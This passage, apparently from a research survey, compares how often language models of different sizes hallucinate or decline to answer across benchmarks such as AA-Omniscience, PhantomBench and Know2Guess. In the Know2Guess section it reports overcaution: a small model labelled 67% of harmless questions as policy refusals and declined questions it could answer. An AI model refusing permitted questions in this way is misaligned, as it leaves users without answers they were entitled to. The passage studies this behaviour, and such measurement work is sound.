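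Results from prompting qualify even that broader claim. In *MetaFaith*, a request in the prompt raised the scores of both base models without further training. The base Qwen model gained 0.13, partly because the best prompt was chosen for each set of questions, but its final score of 0.58 is still close to that of a model that always sounds certain.

Reinforcement learning produced the highest scores, including in Qwen3-1.7B, the only model under 3 billion parameters that had all the main treatments. In that model, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning reached 0.64 and reinforcement learning with self-assessment reached 0.82. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the second method also started with supervised fine-tuning, used different training questions and had the model report numbers instead of words. A fairer test would fine-tune the same model on its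 own answers with numerical scores attached, then add reinforcement learning with the same questions. Eikema and colleagues trained a version of OLMo 2 13B to predict numerical confidence without reinforcement learning. It scored 0.81 on PopQA, against 0.78 for the version that used words.

The choice of what to reward matters more than whether the training uses rewards at all. Liu and colleagues rewarded confidence scores that matched the model's samples. Ordinary RLHF rewards what raters prefer. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues that found a bias against hedged text in the preference data. A model trained on such preferences could learn to hedge less than its base version, even when its samples disagree.

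## Abstention and false answers across sizes of instruction-tuned models

Most people use models as developers release them, without the further training or careful prompts that can make a small model hedge. Benchmarks of released instruction-tuned models show how often they decline to answer, and whether larger models are better at declining the questions they would get wrong.

### Accuracy, abstention and hallucination rates

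Suppose two models answer the same 30 of 100 questions correctly. Model A answers the other 70 wrongly, while model B answers 14 of them wrongly and declines 56.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers out of all questions) | 30% | 30% |
| Abstention rate (declined questions out of all questions) | 0% | 56% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong answers out of questions not answered correctly) | 100% | 20% |

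The two models recall the same facts, but model A gives five times as many false answers. Some benchmarks divide wrong answers by all questions, which gives a rate of 70% for model A and 14% for model B. Others divide by attempted questions, which gives 70% and 32%. Published hallucination rates are therefore often not comparable.

Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, found a real pair like the one in this example. They drew random subjects from Wikidata, such as people, businesses and paintings, and asked 25 models for a 200-word overview of each subject that included three particular facts, such as a person's birthplace. Software compared each response with a description of the subject and classified it as a match, a hallucination or an abstention.

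Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each matched the description for 38.8% of subjects. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and declined to answer on 31.2%, while Gemma hallucinated on 58.7% and declined on 2.5%. In the matching responses, both models got about half of the requested facts wrong.

Their knowledge may not be quite equal, though. Llama reached 38.8% while attempting only 69% of the questions, and it might have matched more descriptions if it had attempted them all. The classification agreed with human judgment only 79% of the time.

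The benchmark's accuracy score gives an abstention a third of full marks, which favours models that decline often. Llama scored 29% and Gemma 20%, but without that credit they would have scored about 18% and 19%. A model that declined every question would score 33% before the adjustment for difficulty, more than any model in the study with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

### AA-Omniscience: accuracy rises with size, but hallucination doesn't reliably fall

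Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked 36 models 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models had no search tools, and the prompt told them that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. With $c$ right answers and $i$ wrong ones out of $N$ questions, the benchmark's main score is

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{N}$$

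Model A above would score −40 and model B would score 16. A model that declined every question would score 0 and would have placed fourth, because only three models scored above zero.

The index can also be written in terms of accuracy $a$ and hallucination rate $h$:

$$\text{index} = 100\,\bigl[a - h(1-a)\bigr]$$

The score is positive only if the hallucination rate $h$ is below $a/(1-a)$, where $a$ is accuracy. A model with 40% accuracy therefore needs a hallucination rate below about 67%, but a model with 10% accuracy needs one below about 11%. A small model with accuracy that low has to decline nearly every question it can't answer to avoid a negative score.

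Among the models with published parameter counts, accuracy clearly rose with size, as the law in *Predictable Confabulations* suggests, but hallucination rates did not consistently fall. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 and its 49-billion-parameter Llama Nemotron Super had higher index scores than some models of similar or larger size.

A smaller model can score higher on the index without recalling more facts. Two models with 10% and 15% accuracy and the same 80% hallucination rate would score −62 and −53. If the first model's hallucination rate dropped to 50%, its score would rise to −35, well above the second model's. At low accuracy, the index depends mostly on how often a model guesses.

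Hallucination rates vary widely among very large models too. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026), a blog post that collected scores from the benchmark, lists rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) and 28% for GLM-5.2 (753 billion).

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* replaced the earlier version of the test in October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on it, 79%, and the highest index score, 67. These figures imply a hallucination rate of about 57%, which is the share of questions the model answered wrongly out of those it didn't get right.

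LFM3-1.7B, Liquid AI's hybrid model, had the third-lowest hallucination rate at 8%, behind two versions of Google's Gemini 4 at 4%. So a model with under 2 billion parameters can avoid most false answers, but this doesn't show that it declines the right questions, because a model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%.

### PhantomBench: questions about things that don't exist

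Testing a model only on things that don't exist avoids having to decide which facts it should know. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) contains 62,411 such items, made by recombining parts of real names.

For technical terms, they replaced half the words in a real term with other words, some of them blends. For example, they combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule" and changed "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". For named things, such as events and conferences, they attached a rarer phrase to a common pattern, which produced "Battle for Wagner" and "Methods in Intelligent Human". They then discarded every candidate that appeared in a corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens.

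Some prompts asked whether the item exists, and others assumed it does by asking about its meaning, date or place. Another language model judged whether each response abstained, and those that didn't counted as hallucinations.

The table shows hallucination rates on samples of about 1,000 terms and 1,000 named things. The columns for other questions average the results for meaning, date and place.

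| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: other questions | Named things: does it exist? | Named things: other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 16.8% | 14.9% | 13.6% | 32.1% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 4.1% | 8.2% | 7.5% | 23.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 5.4% | 4.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2% | 4.4% | 3.5% | 12.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.8% | 11.5% | 8.0% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 10.3% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
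| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9% | 26.1% | 8.0% | 25.4% |

In the Qwen 3 family, hallucination fell by more than half between 1.7 billion and 14 billion parameters, then rose sharply at 32 billion. On questions that presuppose a named thing exists, the largest Qwen model did slightly worse than the smallest, and the larger Llama model did much worse than the smaller one.

The larger models could still recognize most of the items as invented. Qwen 3 32B wrongly accepted only 3.8% of the terms when asked directly whether they existed, about the same as the 14-billion-parameter version. The rise came mainly from questions that presuppose the item exists. (A direct question about existence also invites doubt, so the two kinds of question aren't equally hard.)

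Models of similar size from different families differed even more. Across the full benchmark, the average hallucination rate was 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, 9.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 33.9% for Mistral 7B and 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Newer models weren't always better. When asked what a named but nonexistent thing was, Gemma 2 9B hallucinated 20% of the time, while Gemma 3 12B did so 86% of the time.

A model can have a low rate of false answers about invented items because it declines too many questions in general. Jung and Gonen therefore also asked about common, real concepts. Most models declined these questions less often than those about invented items, but the models that did best on invented items, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to decline more questions about real concepts.

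An abstention can also contain false information. Jung and Gonen checked 64 responses counted as abstentions and found hallucinated claims in 17%. Qwen 3 8B, for instance, wrote that the "Delta Air train crash" didn't seem to be a documented event, but then claimed that a train derailment near the airport in Atlanta had grounded a Delta plane in 2017.

How often a model abstains on invented items may also indicate how often it abstains on rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept, abstention rates on invented items correlated at 0.78 with rates on rare real concepts, but only at 0.31 with rates on common ones. The benchmark is therefore useful for predicting where a model will abstain, but a model may have learned some of the rare concepts and should answer questions about those.

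### Know2Guess: answerable and unanswerable questions together

*Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mixed 867 answerable questions from public datasets with 213 that have no supported answer. Some of the unanswerable questions involve invented people or works, such as a mural in a town that doesn't exist. Others leave out information needed to choose an answer. Under the standard prompt, each model had to label its output as an answer, an admission that it didn't know, or a policy refusal, with policy refusals reserved for safety restrictions.

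| Model | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: "don't know" | Unanswerable: "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.2% | 8.9% | 12.5% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.7% | 39.4% | 32.9% | 80.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.4% | 58.4% | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.3% | 29.8% | 36.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.3% | 46.0% | 5.7% | 92.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 44.2% | 52.2% | 3.6% | 93.9% |

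Qwen2.5-1.5B marked 67% of its outputs as policy refusals, although the questions were harmless. A policy refusal doesn't express uncertainty, so Meng and colleagues gave no credit for it. The smallest model may have been bad at choosing among the three labels.

Qwen2.5-1.5B would have a hallucination rate of only about 10% on the answerable questions under the AA-Omniscience formula, because it gave so few answers of any kind. But it got 29% of these questions right when it was prompted instead for its best guess, so its low hallucination rate came partly from refusing questions it could answer.

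Llama 3 8B, by contrast, answered almost everything. But a shorter version of the instructions raised its abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 11% to 73%, while its abstention rate on answerable ones rose only to 6%. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 4 percentage points. Llama could evidently recognize many of the unanswerable questions it had answered under the standard prompt.

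### Well-placed and indiscriminate abstention

A model with a high abstention rate may be declining the questions it would get wrong, or it may be declining indiscriminately. A test with only unanswerable questions can't show which.

Know2Guess counts every abstention on an answerable question as unnecessary. This is too strict for small models, because a model should decline a question if it never learned the answer, even when the answer is public.

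The prompt that asked for a best guess can be used to estimate whether a model declines the questions it would have got wrong. With that prompt, Qwen2.5-3B answered 32.2% of the answerable questions correctly. With the standard prompt, it declined 32.9% and answered 27.7% correctly, a drop of 4.5 points. Declining the same number at random would have lowered its score by about 10.6 points (32.9% of 32.2%). The model therefore seems to have chosen which questions to decline better than chance, although it still answered another 39% incorrectly. The estimate is rough because changing the prompt can also change a model's answers.

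A high abstention rate can be misleading. A prompt with extra formatting marks led Qwen2.5-1.5B to decline 94% of the unanswerable questions, about as many as the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. But it also declined 69% of the answerable ones, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell to 2.4%, compared with 29% when it had to guess.

Even the two models with the best overall scores were far better at declining invented, unanswerable questions than real questions they couldn't answer. Qwen3.5-9B declined 92.5% of the unanswerable questions, but it declined only 11% of the answerable questions it didn't get right and answered the rest wrongly. Mistral Small declined 6% of the answerable questions it didn't get right. Some of the errors may be correct answers in an unexpected form, because the scoring required an exact match with an accepted answer.

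The models may have recognized the unanswerable questions by their style. Meng and colleagues trained a simple classifier that used only the words and short letter sequences in the questions. Given one unanswerable and one answerable question, it identified the unanswerable one about 98% of the time. The classifier contains no facts about the subjects, so a model could also do well on these questions without detecting gaps in its knowledge.

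### Size or tuning?

Larger models might abstain better because they can more accurately distinguish facts they have learned from facts they haven't, or because developers tuned them differently. Most of the comparisons above vary both model size and tuning, so they can't separate these explanations.

Llama 3.3 70B is larger than Llama 3.1 8B, but it also had later tuning. Results from Robertson and colleagues help separate the effects of size and tuning because they include Llama 3.1 405B. The last column of the table shows how often a model declined when it failed to match the description.

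| Model | Matched | Hallucinated | Declined | Share of non-matches declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 30.0% | 31.2% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 55.4% | 6.8% | 37.9% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.2% | 25.4% | 6.4% | 20% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 22.2% | 21.8% | 55.9% | 72% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 47.2% | 13.9% | 38.9% | 74% |

Llama 3.3 70B seldom declined to answer, while both Llama 3.1 models, one smaller and one larger, often did. Its poor result in PhantomBench therefore probably reflects its tuning more than its size. The larger Llama 3.1 model declined a much greater share of the questions it couldn't answer than the smaller one did. The two GPT-oss models, which OpenAI released together, declined almost the same share as each other, even though the larger one matched more than twice as many descriptions.

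The Qwen 3 training method also changes at the size where hallucination rises. According to Alibaba's 2025 technical report, the models with up to 14 billion parameters learned largely from the outputs of larger Qwen models, while the 32-billion-parameter model went through a longer tuning process with several stages of reinforcement learning. The steady improvement from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters is therefore reasonable evidence that size helps when models are trained similarly. The worse result at 32 billion could come from the different tuning, so it isn't good evidence that larger models hallucinate more.

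Meng and colleagues also tested Google's FLAN-T5 models at 250 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters. These models received similar instruction tuning at each size, though their Transformer design differs somewhat from that of the other models here. None of them declined any questions, so more parameters alone did not produce abstention, at least in this range.

Specialized training can raise or lower a model's hallucination rate without changing its size. MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, hallucinated on 47% of questions about invented biomedical terms, compared with 90% for the general model. For Mistral 7B, specialized training had the opposite effect. Its biomedical version hallucinated on 76% of such questions, compared with 67% for the general model. Its legal version hallucinated on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general model.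 These changes are as large as most of the differences between model sizes in PhantomBench.

In the experiments described in the previous section, Cohen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues each gave models of different sizes the same training, so their results are better controlled than most comparisons of released models. In both, size made little difference to how well the trained models handled their own uncertainty.

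Tuning therefore explains more of the variation in how often small models decline to answer, while size has a clearer effect on how many questions they can answer. Larger models may also be better at abstaining on the questions they would get wrong, as in Llama 3.1 and the smaller Qwen 3 models, but the evidence comes from few families. A direct test would tune base models of several sizes with the same method, then compare how many correct answers each loses for every wrong answer it avoids. The test would need separate "I don't know" training examples for each model, because a 1-billion-parameter model may not have learned a fact that a 10-billion-parameter model has.
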